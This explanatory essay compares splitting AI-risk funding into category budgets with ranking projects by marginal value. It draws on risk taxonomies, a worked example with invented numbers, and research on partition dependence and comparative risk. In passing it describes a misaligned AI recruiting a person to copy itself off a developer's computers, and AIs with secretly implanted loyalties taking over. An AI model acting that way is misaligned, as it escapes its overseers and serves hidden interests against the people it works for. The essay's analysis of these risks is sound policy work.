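# Ranking Interventions by Marginal Value Instead of Budgeting by Risk Category

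## What are category budgets, and how can relabelling change what gets funded?

A funder who wants to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot pay for every project. One common way to choose is to divide the money by type of risk first, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or people who use AI as a weapon. Each of these sums is a *category budget*, set before the funder compares projects across categories. The alternative is *marginal ranking*. The funder ranks all projects on a single list by how much expected harm each further dollar prevents, whatever their category, and funds them in that order until the money runs out.

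Funders do use category budgets, though rarely in a pure form. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends how to spend money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, split its main 2026 grant round into three tracks. The Main Track has $10–20 million. A Freedom Track, concerned with avoiding concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, concerned with empowering the disempowered, have $2–4 million each. According to the fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*, each specialised track has its own evaluators, who focus on that track's values, but evaluators in any track may consider every eligible application. The separation is stricter in the fund's separate rounds on themes such as climate change and animal welfare, where only that theme's evaluators read the applications.

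Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered money for work on a single category of AI risk. Longview wanted proposals that focused tightly on that problem and excluded "adjacent issues like AI safety".

### How published lists of AI risks differ

Discussions of catastrophic AI risk often use three categories. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, perhaps to the point of taking control away from people. *Misuse* means a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. *Power concentration* means AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else.

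These sound like three separate boxes. But people who draw up lists of AI risks, or *carvings*, put the walls in different places. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's carving, which has four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
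- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single person or system would have prevented it.

The DeepMind team don't give power concentration its own risk area. They discuss it under misuse, where they warn that automation may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the AI, and under structural risks, where they mention surveillance and dictatorships that become impossible to dislodge.

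*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control over AI under malfunctions, alongside everyday unreliability such as made-up legal citations, whereas DeepMind puts misalignment and mistakes in separate categories. Loss of control stays under malfunctions even when a person has told the AI to undermine human control, which many readers would call misuse. Power concentration has no heading here either. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" to mean risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society, and they note that the European Union's AI Act uses the same word for something else.

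Other lists spread these risks across still more categories. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* places the centralisation of power under socioeconomic and environmental harms. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, sorts risks by who is responsible and counts states and corporations among the possible misusers, so a coup carried out with AI would presumably be misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several such lists and calls the categorisation "fairly subjective".

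Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar defences, and they say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. A loose grouping like this does no damage in a research plan, but it can do damage once each group has its own budget.

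A *secret loyalty* is probably the hardest case to categorise. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. Longview Philanthropy lists work on secret loyalties under power concentration. Under DeepMind's definitions, how to classify a takeover by such an AI seems to depend on who implanted the loyalty. If foreign hackers did, the AI is acting against the developer's intent, which makes it misaligned. If the developer's own chief executive did, it is much less clear whose intent the AI has gone against. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats leaders inside AI projects as the greatest source of this danger. Forethought's *ML research directions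 for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds that a misaligned AI system could also be the culprit.

Projects can also fit more than one category. A Future of Life Institute grant programme on power concentration funded a call for research on preventing misuse, through tamper-resistant safeguards for AI models that anyone can download. The reasoning is that open models spread power more widely, but users can remove the safeguards and then misuse the models.

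The spillover can also be harmful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A manager who looks only at misalignment would miss this added risk.

### Expected harm and marginal value

Comparing projects across categories requires a common measure. The usual one starts from a list of *scenarios*, mutually exclusive ways the future could go, each with a probability *p* and a *severity weight* *w* that says how bad it is relative to the others. *Expected harm* is the sum of probability times severity over all the scenarios:

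H = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

The *marginal value* of a project is how much it lowers H, given everything the funder has already paid for. A second team doing the same research as the first may therefore add very little, even if it is just as talented.

Single projects shift these probabilities by small amounts, so it is convenient to measure the shifts in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. A project that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 8% to 7.8% is worth 20 basis points if the catastrophe has a severity weight of 1.

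A way of allocating money is *carving-invariant* if relabelling or regrouping the risks does not change its results, as long as the projects, probabilities and values stay the same. This seems like a modest requirement, since it is hard to see why changing only the headings should change which researchers get the money.

### Five projects and thirty million dollars

The numbers in this example are invented. They are there to make the arithmetic visible, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

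There are four catastrophic scenarios. In S1, an AI takes over with goals that nobody intended (8%). In S2, a group of people openly seizes power with AI's help (3%). In S3, someone uses AI to start a pandemic (2%). In S4, an AI with a secretly implanted loyalty takes over (2%). The remaining 85% covers futures with none of these. All four catastrophes have a severity weight of 1, so total expected harm is 1,500 basis points.

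The funder has $30 million and can choose from five projects that cost $10 million each. The table shows how much each project reduces the probability of each scenario, in basis points.

| Project | S1: unintended AI takeover | S2: open seizure of power | S3: AI-assisted pandemic | S4: takeover by secretly loyal AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
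| B: information security | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| C: misuse safeguards | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| D: checks on government use of AI | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| E: a second alignment project | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The reductions add up, so E lowers S1 by 18 basis points whether or not A is also funded. The effects of real alignment projects would probably overlap.

Unlike the other projects, Project B helps a little everywhere, which is realistic for security work. Shah and colleagues want strong security so that malicious people cannot steal a dangerous model, and they also draw on computer security when they treat a possibly misaligned AI as an untrusted insider. Forethought recommends information security as a guard against secret loyalties. Project D represents measures like those in Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, such as comprehensive logs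 of how government uses AI and limits on how much autonomous force any one person can command.

Now the funder sets up three category budgets of $10 million, each with its own manager. Every manager picks the project that does most for their own category and ignores its effects on the others. This is stricter than real practice, though perhaps not by much. In its call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy judges a proposal's theory of change by whether the work would help people understand or reduce extreme power concentration. It also asks applicants to consider whether their work could worsen other extreme risks, but it does not ask about benefits outside the category.

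Suppose first that the funder uses the familiar labels and files the secretly loyal AI under misalignment, because it is still an AI taking over. The misalignment manager then handles S1 and S4, the misuse manager S3, and the power-concentration manager S2. In the misalignment column, A scores 22, B 14, D 3 and E 18, so the misalignment manager funds A. The misuse manager chooses C (14) over B (5), and the power-concentration manager chooses D (12) over B (5). Together, A, C and D cut expected harm by 22 + 14 + 15 = 51 basis points.

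Suppose instead that the funder sorts the risks by the source of the danger. "Unintended goals" covers S1, "implanted goals" covers S4, and "human use" covers S2 and S3. The manager for unintended goals still picks A (20, against 18 for E). The manager for human use picks C (14, against 12 for D and 10 for B). But the manager for implanted goals considers only S4, where B is the best project (6, against 3 for D and 2 for A). The funder therefore funds A, B and C, for a total of 22 + 24 + 14 = 60 basis points.

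The relabelling moved $10 million from government oversight work to information security work, which reduced the risk of catastrophe by 9 more basis points. Nobody had learned anything new about AI or the projects in the meantime.

The funder can try all six ways of grouping the four scenarios into three categories, but none of them funds E, the third most valuable project on the list. A beats E in whichever category contains S1, and each manager can afford only one project. Three of the groupings yield 51 basis points, two yield 60, and one, which puts S1 and S3 together, yields 61. B gets money exactly when S4 has a category to itself, which is a strange reason to fund a project whose largest single benefit is in S1.

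If the secretly loyal AI is moved from misalignment to power concentration, where Longview puts it, the managers still fund A, C and D. Relabelling therefore does not always change what gets funded, but the funder cannot tell whether it does without working through the projects.

A defender of category budgets could reply, with some justification, that the equal split is to blame. Equal shares are a natural default (experiments on grouping suggest that people drift towards them), but funders don't have to use them. If a funder keeps the familiar labels but gives misalignment $20 million and power concentration $10 million, the managers choose A, E and D, for 55 basis points. If misalignment gets all $30 million, they choose A, E and B, for 64 basis points, which are the same three projects that a direct ranking would pick.

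But the funder could not work that out from each category's share of the risk. Misalignment accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points of risk in this example, which might suggest giving it two thirds of the money, but not all of it. The $30 million misalignment budget also does well partly by luck, since 10 of B's 24 basis points come from S2 and S3, which the misalignment manager never looked at. To set the budgets well, the funder would first have to compare projects across categories, but category budgets are supposed to be set before that comparison.

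If the funder has to make the comparison anyway, it might as well use it to choose the projects. Would ranking projects directly remove the dependence on labels, and what would the funder give up?

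## Does grouping alone change where people put money and probability?

People tend towards equal shares for whatever groups they see, so regrouping the same options can change how they divide their money. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*.

In the best-known demonstration, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005, *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*) asked graduate students how a university should divide its financial aid budget among six family income brackets. Some students saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it. Others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary and that any bracket could get 0% or 100% of the money. Families at or below $75,000 got 95.9% of the money in the first version and 47.7% in the second.

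Equal shares would have given those families five sixths of the money (83%) in the first version and one sixth (17%) in the second. The students gave them more than that both times, presumably because they wanted to help poorer families, but they stayed too close to equal shares to reach the same split in both versions.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment at Wesleyan University, where the end of need-blind admissions had led to protests and people might be expected to hold firm views on aid. Among 121 participants, the shares were 94.7% and 49.4%, and the grouping accounted for 76% of the variation in answers. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of brackets side by side and filled in one set, chosen by the last digit of their student ID. The shares were still 93.0% and 51.7%,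 even though participants could see that the brackets were arbitrary. People who received financial aid were no less affected.

The task may exaggerate the problem, though. The instructions gave the total budget but not the number of applicants in each bracket, so participants had little information to use except the brackets.

Another of the 2005 experiments is closer to a funder's situation. Fox, Ratner and Lieb asked people to divide a hypothetical donation among one international charity fund and four local ones. When all five funds were in a single list, the international fund got 21% on average, close to an equal share. When the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading, it got 55%. Grouping the local funds moved about a third of the whole donation away from them.

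Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated both experiments online with 607 Americans, following a plan registered in advance. The effects are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The effect on financial aid fell from 3.54 in the original to 2.12, which is still very large. The effect on charity donations, in the experiment that looks more like category budgeting, fell by about two thirds, from 1.34 to 0.43.

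Some studies have found no effect of grouping. Fox, Ratner and Lieb had reported that people picking sweets spread their choices across the bowls, so the way the sweets were divided among bowls changed what people took. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three experiments with 300 people, one of which closely matched the original, and found no effect in adults and no clear effect in children. *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues, 2020) asked 80 adults to share 12 food tokens fairly among four zoo animals, two with a box each and two sharing a box. A fair split would put six tokens in the two single boxes combined, and the adults put in 6.16 on average, which is not reliably different from six. Grouping seems to have little effect when the recipients are easy to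 count and the fair answer is obvious.

### Company projects and divisions

Companies have their own version of category budgets, which they call *strategic buckets*: sums set aside for certain types of project, such as safe ones and risky ones. Fügener, Schiffels and Thonemann (2025), in *Project Portfolio Selection with Strategic Buckets*, start from a manager who spreads money evenly over the buckets and then evenly over the project types inside each bucket. Each project type then receives

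share = (1 / number of buckets) × (1 / number of project types in its bucket)

Suppose there are 40 project types, ordered from safest to riskiest. Without buckets, this manager puts a quarter of the money into the ten safest types. If the company draws a line after the tenth type and calls the two sides "safe" and "risky", the ten safest types get half. If the company moves the line to the middle, they get a quarter again.

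People in laboratory experiments showed the same tendency, though less mechanically. They chose how much to put into each bucket and which projects to fund. In these set-ups, a rational person would have funded only the project type that suited their appetite for risk, but participants tended to spread money evenly between buckets and again within them. The result held for students and for a more varied online group. Where the boundaries between buckets fell influenced these participants even though they set the budgets themselves, unlike the managers in the five-project example, who received fixed budgets.

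Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, also found in archival company accounts that firms with several business units are biased towards dividing capital equally among them. Economists had usually attributed this to conflicts of interest between headquarters and divisions. To test whether it also happens without such conflicts, Bardolet and colleagues asked experienced managers to allocate capital in a hypothetical firm, where nobody had a division to defend. The allocations still varied with how the firm was split into divisions and subdivisions. Office politics may still play a part in real firms, but the bias can arise without it.

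Equal shares can produce worse results. *Grouping Promotes Equality* describes three studies in which people allocated hypothetical transplant organs, and their choices produced less total benefit to patients when they allocated to groups than when they allocated to individuals. A funder trying to reduce expected harm would similarly care about total benefit.

### Probabilities

Grouping also affects the probabilities people assign to events. Risk analysts often list mutually exclusive events and ask an expert for the probability of each. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed in five studies that the answers lean towards equal probabilities for every event on the list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an *ignorance prior*, which gives each listed event the same chance, and then adjust it too little. The bias was weaker in people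 who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared in leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a weighted mix of the support a person sees for an event and an equal share for each event on the list. If the weights were 80% and 20% (invented figures) and the evidence alone would lead someone to give a catastrophe a 5% chance, its judged probability on a list of four events would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. If the catastrophe were then split into two versions that the evidence puts at 2.5% each, the list would have five events, and each version would get 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6%. The total judged probability of the catastrophe would rise by a third, from 9% to 12%, without any new evidence.

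Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had offered a different account in 1994, called *support theory*. On this account people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description has a certain amount of support *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a description into named parts tends to raise its support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, if "an AI takes over" has support 1 and "no AI takes over" has support 9, the judged probability of a takeover is 10%. Expanding the first description to "an AI takes over, either with unintended goals or with a secretly implanted loyalty" might raise its support to 1.5. The judged probability would then be about 14%, though the event is the same.

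Both accounts predict that splitting a small risk into named parts will make it look bigger, but for different reasons. Fox and Clemen argue that neither reminders, vague categories, nor participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants can fully explain the effect.

Experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003 tested the equal-shares explanation more directly, because they changed the wording of a question without adding new causes to think about. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. Across three such questions, 49% of people given the second wording answered with the matching equal share (one in seven for the weather), compared with 19% of those given the first.

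Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. The median answer for Sunday was 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. Another question was about a job applicant competing with 99 others for ten places. The average estimate of the applicant's chances was 60% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no matter and 48% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

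Here are the effect sizes for money and probability together. The original figure of 0.55 is a single estimate pooled over three questions.

| Task | Original *d* | Replication *d* | Replicated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to income brackets | 3.54 | 2.12 | Li |
| Donations to charity funds | 1.34 | 0.43 | Li |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 0.55 | 0.25 | Ding and Feldman |
| A given team wins a lacrosse title | 0.55 | 0.15 | Ding and Feldman |
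| A given stock rises the most | 0.55 | 0.08 | Ding and Feldman |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 0.87 | 0.48 | Ding and Feldman |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 0.47 | 0.40 | Ding and Feldman |

Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication with weaker effects. That seems fair, although FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as "mixed". The lacrosse result depends on which statistical test you use, and the stock result fails on all the main tests.

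The failed replication that matters most to a funder is probably that of the one study in which people had to make a decision. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $50 if one particular stock rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23% took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11% with the wording that suggested thirty stocks. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is weak evidence that people decide better than they estimate, because the replication didn't pay anyone according to their choice and the wording hadn't changed the stock estimates either.

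### What weakens the effect

Two habits could produce these results. One is spreading, where people give something to every group because they like variety or fairness. The other is anchoring, where people start from equal shares because they have nothing better and then adjust too little. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) treats both as cases of one tendency, in which people sort the options into groups and then lean towards equal amounts for each group, whether they are allocating money or probability.

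The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because better information should help someone who is anchoring but may do little for someone who wants every group to get something. Li tested whether people with a stronger desire for variety showed more partition dependence and found no sign that they did, which is weak evidence against a taste for variety as the cause.

There may be a third cause. In experiments reported in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked people to choose one charity to receive $10, with a chance that the donation would really be made. When the menu listed three animal charities separately and put three environmental ones on a single line, 85% chose an animal charity. With the layout reversed, 53% did. A tendency to spread choices evenly can't explain this difference, because each person chose only one charity. Tannenbaum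 and colleagues found that people took the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. A published list of AI risks might give a newcomer a similar hint about what the field considers important.

Knowledge of the subject and strong preferences both reduced the effect in the early studies. The evidence on experience is weaker. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found that people with more experience of wine were less influenced by whether a wine list was grouped by country or by grape. Li reproduced the effect of grouping but found no sign that expertise reduced it (p = 0.84). The original measure of expertise was also crude. One reviewer of the replication plan remarked in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) that drinking more bottles of wine doesn't make someone an expert.

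Changing the units looks more promising. In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, Bogard, West and Fox (2026) asked 165 Americans how a country's wealth should be divided. Participants gave the richest fifth 27% when it was one group and 48% when it was split into three. In a later experiment, 402 people judged how fair a given distribution was. Grouping affected their judgments when they saw each group's share of total wealth, but not reliably when they saw average wealth per percentile, which already accounts for group size. Using value per dollar could similarly reduce the effect of grouping on a funder's decisions, since it doesn't grow when more projects are added to a category.

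### Do professional grantmakers have this bias?

Nobody appears to have run these experiments on professional grantmakers, so the evidence has to come from people in comparable jobs. Decision analysts, experienced managers and, in a study that Ding and Feldman cite, experienced human resources professionals all showed some partition dependence. Private investors are also a useful comparison because they risk their own money. According to *Naive Buying Diversification and Narrow Framing among Individual Investors*, people who buy several stocks on one day often divide the money equally among them. They still do this when they have more experience or more at stake, but less often.

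A grantmaker, though, has weeks rather than minutes to decide, reads proposals, and usually has strong opinions about which risks are worst, all of which should weaken the pull toward an even split. An even split also isn't always a mistake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two smaller tracks have equal budgets, which could reflect the bias or a sensible choice by a fund with no reason to favour either track.

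These effects probably carry over to grantmakers in direction, but not in size. The huge financial-aid figures come from people who knew almost nothing about the applicants, so the more modest effects on charity donations and probabilities are a better guess. The effect on probabilities may be the bigger worry, because knowledge is one of the few things that seems to reduce it, and forecasters have no track record of AI takeovers to learn from. Abolishing category budgets would mean the headings no longer determine how the money is split, but a funder who ranks projects directly still has to list scenarios and assign each a probability.

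## Can a risk be ranked apart from what can be done about it?

People who set category budgets often justify them by the size of the risks. They reason that if misalignment is more likely or more deadly than misuse, it should get more money. American environmental officials and their critics argued over the same inference in the 1990s.

### The worst things first

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems by the harm each would still do under the controls already required. They concluded that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. According to David Clarke's encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, the staff rated indoor air pollution and global warming as fairly high risks and hazardous waste sites as fairly low, while the public gave the opposite ratings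 in opinion polls. In 1990, sewage treatment plants and the clean-up of abandoned waste sites still took 70% of the agency's $6 billion budget.

The EPA then asked its Science Advisory Board for advice. The board's first recommendation in *Reducing Risk* (1990) was to look for "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". Elsewhere in the report's summary, it told government agencies to target "the problems that seem to be the most serious". These rules differ because a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce is a very serious problem but offers little opportunity for risk reduction.

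The five-project example shows that a funder who targets the worst scenario can miss the best projects when money does less to reduce that scenario. A funder who spends all $30 million on reducing S1 (an AI takeover with unintended goals), the worst scenario, picks A, E and B, which are also the three best projects overall. But suppose the two alignment projects, A and E, reduced S1 by only half as much. S1 would still be by far the worst scenario, and this funder would still pick A, E and B. Those projects would now cut total expected harm by 45 basis points, while B, C and D would cut it by 53.

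Many states and cities followed the EPA with their own "comparative risk" projects. Clarke describes six usual steps, in which officials and citizens ranked the problems, chose priorities and only then compared strategies. A cheap fix for a low-ranked problem could therefore drop out before anyone had worked out its cost. Washington State, whose project influenced policy more than any other state's, sorted 23 threats into five levels and moved $6.8 million from lower to higher priorities. In 1993 a new director broke up the planning staff behind the project.

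Resources for the Future, a research institute, held a three-day conference on the dispute in November 1992. *Worst Things First* (Finkel and Golding, 1995) collects the papers. Some critics doubted that anyone could tell which risks were bigger or compare cancers with harm to whales. Others, such as Mary O'Brien in her chapter "A Proposal to Address, Rather than Rank, Environmental Problems", thought the country needed solutions rather than a ranking of problems. Another group wanted pollution prevention to be the basic test of any policy, arguing that the public had already decided pollution was undesirable.

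The participants never settled this question. The complaint about solutions also applies to AI budgets, but it doesn't remove the need to measure risk. When money is short, someone has to rank the solutions too, which requires estimating how much harm each would prevent.

### Who decides what counts as one risk?

A ranking by size also depends on where one risk ends and the next begins. EPA testimony later described the 31 items in the agency's comparison as programmes that it had a legal responsibility to manage. Congress had in effect drawn up the list as it passed each law. In a passage that a National Academies report quotes, Finkel and Golding list five places where values enter a comparison of risks: the choice of categories, the definition of risk, the kinds of harm to count, the time frame and the seriousness of the consequences.

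M. Granger Morgan wrote about the problem of categories as a supporter of quantitative ranking, which he had defended at the 1992 conference. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Morgan, Florig and colleagues accept that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories. But they argue that defining the categories requires value choices that can have important effects on the ranking. They suggest that a project consider several ways of grouping the hazards and draw on each. They think repeating the whole exercise with different categories would be useful in principle, but that agencies are unlikely to have the money or the patience.

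In the five-project example, S1 has a probability of 8% and S2, an open seizure of power, has 3%. If someone splits S1 into four routes to takeover of 2% each, S2 becomes the biggest risk on the list. This problem is separate from partition dependence because it would affect even a perfectly unbiased person who put the biggest category first.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have a way of ranking problems that goes beyond size. In its early form, it was a checklist: other things equal, prefer problems that are large, solvable and neglected. That gave no way of trading one quality against another. The philosopher William MacAskill later published definitions that do, and Michael Plant discusses them in *How should we prioritise among the world's problems*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis:

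- Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage points of the problem solved per 1% increase in the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiply the three and the units in the middle cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

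Suppose a problem accounts for 500 basis points of expected harm, so solving 1% of it prevents 5 basis points. The world spends $200 million on it, so another $1 million is a 0.5% increase. If a 1% increase in spending solves another 0.2% of the problem, the extra $1 million prevents 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 basis points.

The formula needs all three factors because most problems have diminishing returns. People tend to take the easiest opportunities first, so the good another dollar does depends on how much has already been spent. Plant points out that if every dollar did as much good as the last, neglectedness would drop out of the formula, leaving only scale and the cost of solving a given share of the problem.

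The separate factors depend on how problems are divided up. Suppose someone merges the invented problem with an identical one. Solving 1% of the merged problem now prevents 10 basis points, so scale doubles. But the merged problem already receives $400 million, so an extra million is only a 0.25% increase and neglectedness halves. Solvability stays the same, and the result is still 0.5 basis points per million. When an advocate calls a risk "huge" or "neglected", the label may therefore partly reflect how the category was drawn.

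Real problems are rarely identical, and when they differ, even the product is ambiguous. If the second problem offers only 0.1 basis points per million, the merged heading is worth 0.5, 0.1 or something in between, depending on how the next million is split between the two problems. Climate change is a heading of this kind. Drought-resistant crops could help a lot with the warming most people expect but very little in the most extreme scenarios, so "the solvability of climate change" has no single value until someone specifies what they would do about it.

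### Plant's argument

Plant defines a "cause" as a problem and an "intervention" as a solution. Anyone who wants to make progress on a problem must eventually use a particular solution, so Plant asks what it could mean to evaluate a problem as a whole before looking at the solutions.

Plant thinks a problem can be ranked apart from its solutions when something is true of *all* of them, which can happen in three ways, one for each factor. The problem may be impossible to solve, as with building a perpetual motion machine, so nobody needs to study the blueprints. Other people may be about to solve it anyway. If someone is already pulling a child out of a pond, it doesn't help to jump in too. Or the problem may be so small that even a complete solution would be worth less than some available alternative. Plant's tentative example is saving a rare species of beetle. In each case a funder can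 quickly rule out the whole problem.

Most of the problems that a funder seriously considers will survive this screening. To rank them, the funder has to put numbers into the formula, and Plant doesn't see where those numbers could come from except particular solutions, even if the funder only weighs the solutions intuitively. The relevant solutions are the best ones, since funders don't plan to fund the median one. But estimating how much good the best solutions do per dollar is evaluating interventions. Ranking the problems and evaluating the interventions therefore take the same inputs and give answers in the same units, and it would be very strange if the answers differed.

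On this view, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" is shorthand for saying that the best solutions to poverty *we know of* do more good per dollar than the best ones we know of for climate change. Likewise, someone who says that misalignment should get more money than misuse is making a claim about alignment projects and misuse safeguards, whether or not they have any in mind.

This worries Plant for two reasons. First, a ranking of problems is only as good as the list of solutions behind it, even though it looks comprehensive. Second, mistakes tend to last, because people who discard a "bucket" after seeing nothing valuable in it have little reason to look there again. He suspects this is part of why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

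He doesn't think the method is deeply mistaken, and he proposes a modest revision: screen out the hopeless problems, make rough estimates for the best solutions to the rest, then do the explicit calculations. Categories still have some use under this revision, but a funder can't set the size of each budget before looking at projects.

Robert Wiblin, whom Plant quotes, defends the older checklist because, when information is scarce, it gets research moving faster than attempting a persuasive cost-effectiveness estimate would. Plant accepts that people can compare problems in their heads, but he doesn't think that using a calculator makes it a different kind of comparison. Both could be right, since the checklist may be faster and still depend on guesses about solutions.

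Plant's restatement still leaves a difficulty, because it matches problems with their best solutions and some solutions help with several problems. Information security (B), the most valuable project in the original five-project example, helps with all three familiar categories. If we rank each category by the total value of the best project that helps with it, all three score 24 basis points and the ranking is useless. If we count only the benefits inside each category, we repeat the calculation of the managers who passed B over.

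### Dividing the work of comparison

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Plant credits with first showing how the three factors combine, gives the best case for keeping the two stages apart. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he splits the value of a project *x* in an area *X* into two parts:

G(x) = C(X) × L(x)

G(x) is the good the project does per dollar, and C(X) is the good done per dollar invested in the area as a whole. L(x), the *leverage ratio*, says how many times better or worse the project is than its area. To compare it with a project *y* in another area *Y*, divide one equation by the other:

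G(x) / G(y) = [C(X) / C(Y)] × [L(x) / L(y)]

The comparison now has one part about areas and one about projects, and Cotton-Barratt argues that they call for different methods. Explicit models are especially valuable for comparing whole areas, because people have little everyday experience of doing so, feedback is poor, and intuition handles very large numbers badly. A project's leverage depends on more familiar things, such as whether the team is competent and the plan sensible. People who estimate what companies are worth judge such things all the time and find out whether they were right.

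The equation is true by definition, since L(x) is G(x) divided by C(X), and that limits what it can prove. Cotton-Barratt notes in a footnote that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, may have one leverage ratio relative to global health and another relative to malaria treatment. Suppose a charity does 10 units of good per dollar. Its leverage is 5 if it is placed in an area that averages 2 units and 2 if it is placed in an area that averages 5, though it does the same amount of good either way. Relabelling doesn't affect a funder who multiplies C(X) by L(x), but it can change the budgets of a funder who sets them by C(X) alone.

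Plant's argument also applies to C(X), because the value of an area as a whole is a summary of what people can do in it. In a field with a long record, such as medical research, that value may be easier to estimate than the value of any single project. But work on preventing an AI-enabled coup has hardly any record to average over.

The effort of searching is a stronger reason to look at areas first. Evaluating projects in a few promising areas is much easier than finding well-run projects everywhere and then asking which of their areas matter. How much effort this saves depends on whether areas differ more than the projects within them. Cotton-Barratt thought that areas probably varied more, even among plausible candidates, but he was "quite uncertain". Some comparisons are also less prone to error when both projects are in the same area, because doubts about the area's importance affect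 both.

Categories can also show what is missing. A ranking includes only the projects on the list, so it doesn't show when nobody has proposed a project against some serious risk. Cotton-Barratt suggests that funders who find a valuable area with nothing good to fund should advertise this and hope that people come forward. Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals on extreme power concentration is an invitation of this kind. The funder needs the category to find projects, but it can hold each new proposal to the same standard as everything else, without reserving a fixed sum for the category.

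### How much comparison across causes is there?

In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, estimated how ten organisations in the movement divide their effort among three types of prioritisation. *Cause prioritisation* ranks broad causes, *within-cause prioritisation* ranks projects inside a single cause, and *cross-cause prioritisation* ranks projects directly against each other, whatever their cause. The last is closest to marginal ranking.

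The estimates are in full-time equivalents (one person working full time). Within-cause work had 198.1 (89.4%), cause prioritisation 19.5 (8.8%) and cross-cause work 3.95 (1.8%). The researchers concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts".

These numbers are rough and depend heavily on how the team classified people. The Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford, supplies 15.8 of the 19.5 units of cause prioritisation, although the team says it generally doesn't compare causes or projects by name. All 32 units at the Centre for the Governance of AI count as within-cause prioritisation, though much of its research is presumably about AI policy rather than about ranking anything. Rethink Priorities accounts for 3.3 of the 3.95 units of cross-cause work, so it was recommending more of the work it does itself. Still, no plausible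 reclassification would make direct comparison across causes common.

The researchers don't say that everyone should switch to it. They list eight considerations that would favour one type of work or another:

| If... | ...then put more effort into |
|---|---|
| the best projects are scattered over many causes | comparing projects across causes |
| we are confident about our values and about which cause matters most | comparing projects within that cause |
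| causes differ a lot and the projects in each differ little | comparing causes |
| individual projects differ enormously | comparing projects across causes |
| detailed information about projects is out of reach | comparing causes |
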